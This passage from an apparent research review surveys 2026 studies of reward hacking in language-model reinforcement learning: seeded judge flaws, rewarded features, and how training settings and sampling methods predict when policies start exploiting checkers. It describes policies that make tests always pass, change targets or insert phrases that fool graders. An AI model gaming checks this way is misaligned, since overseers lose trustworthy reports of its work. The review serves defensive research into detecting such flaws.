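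Lyu and colleagues also varied the share of cheating solutions among 2,000 examples. In three small models, cheating began earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. The mathematics runs with the four main judges showed a similar trend, though it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Policies never exploited patterns seeded at 0.3%, but they exploited those seeded at 1.2% in two of 112 cases and those seeded at 4% in seven of 112.

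Fine-tuning data may also determine which exploit a model uses. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the contaminated data cheated by making the test always pass. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without such data changed the target to a number it could reach. The models also differ in size, so the comparison isn't clean, but we would expect this result if policies use the exploits they already tend to write.

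Lyu and colleagues also describe CATCH, a 2026 testbed that builds loopholes into programming tasks. Experiments with it showed that a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward affect when hacking emerges. The seeding study tested the same two factors with flaws that real judges already had.

### Flaws that accompany good answers

The 14 patterns in the seeding study all replace a real attempt at the problem. But a judge may also give higher scores for a feature that appears in good answers, such as a particular word. Training can then make that feature more common just by making good answers more common.

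Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with an environment called CHERRL. A policy with 4 billion parameters received an ordinary judge's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its response had a chosen feature. The researchers tried four features on two tasks, one feature per run. Because they knew how much of the reward came from the bonus, they could tell when the policy began to pursue it at the expense of quality.

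They also examined the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and calculated an odds ratio for each feature. The ratio is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
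| Instruction following | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

Features more strongly associated with success, as measured by the odds ratio, tended to become common sooner (rank correlation of about −0.83), though six runs are too few to be sure. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is initially. No hacking occurred in two other runs, and Wang and colleagues suspect the policy wrote the relevant features too rarely to discover the bonus.

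Once discovered, the set format spread more slowly than the other features. The researchers think this was because it was harder to write. When they asked the original policy for each feature directly, it produced the set format 66% of the time and the others at least 95%.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any wrong answer containing a chosen phrase. For each phrase, they measured how often the starting policy used it and whether the responses containing it were better or worse than average by the true reward. Common phrases associated with worse answers caused accuracy to collapse, while those associated with better answers usually just stopped it from improving further.

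Whether the policy came to exploit a rare phrase depended even more on the quality of the answers it appeared in. Phrases that appeared in better answers could still spread because training on correct answers made them more common, while those in worse answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. Low initial exposure to a flaw is therefore less reassuring when the flaw tends to appear in good responses.

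The same experiments show that a lower false-positive rate isn't always safer. One checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept errors in only one direction, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained policy ended up less accurate. The one-sided rule may have taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

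### How the training recipe changes the timing

The starting policy and the judge don't fully determine when hacking begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with one of two known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited the loophole. Policies that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach this point. The onset also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem, and it varied between repeats of the same run.

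This is compatible with the exposure results because the two studies made different comparisons. Lyu and colleagues mainly compared patterns competing in the same run, under the same training settings, while Deng and colleagues compared runs with different settings. Auditors could therefore correctly predict which flaw a policy will exploit first but be wrong about when, if the developer changes the settings.

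Some of the differences fit the idea of exposure. Hacking started earlier when the policy generated more responses per problem, which gave it more chances to write a rare exploit. It also started earlier when the policy trained on easy problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploits.

A simulator built to predict when exploitation begins stores three probabilities for each problem: a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. At each step it draws simulated responses from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using rules learned from real runs. An exploit on one problem can make exploits on other problems more likely.

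After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3% across eight sets of training settings. Estimating the median from five real runs of the larger model per set gave an average error of 23.5%, because the onset varied too much between runs for five to give a precise estimate.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new problem orders, which delayed hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. That average is inflated because one of the standard orders deliberately put the problems most prone to hacking first. The method also requires earlier runs in which hacking occurred and a detector that can recognize that hacking, so it can't predict an unknown flaw.

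Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) likewise argues that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as flaws in the reward. When a flaw is hard to fix, a developer can therefore delay its exploitation by reordering the problems or generating fewer responses.

### Finding unknown flaws and rare responses

An exposure audit needs a list of candidate flaws. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated wrong answers automatically and tested them on deliberately buggy checkers and on stricter versions. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong commands to software tools and 56% of the wrong programs, while the stricter versions accepted none.

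A simple search found an exploit of the mathematics checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. However, it chose from a fixed set of templates that already contained exploits, so the result is weak evidence of how soon a language model would write one. For exposure, Ray measured false-positive rates but chose the propensities by hand. A developer could use the method to find candidate flaws and then check how often the policy produces them.

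Direct sampling can't measure very low propensities to exploit, so the research group EleutherAI tried importance sampling. They started a model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, counted how often one followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. To get this text, they trained a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning and then let the copy reason. They made the main model hack more over time by fine-tuning it on exploits instead of using reinforcement learning.

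The method's early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, it estimated an exploit rate of about three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in 10,000. The method started the model with thoughts about cheating, but most early exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so it missed the most common way the model arrived at them. A developer who trusted such an estimate would wrongly conclude that the model would not find the flaw.

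The trend in the estimates was more useful. It perfectly separated six cases in which exploitation became common from ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that had trained on unrelated data, and EleutherAI warns that separating these cases was much easier than predicting what will happen within a single reinforcement learning run.

False-positive rates can change during training too. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. An audit done before training could therefore become outdated as the policy improves, even if the judge stays the same.
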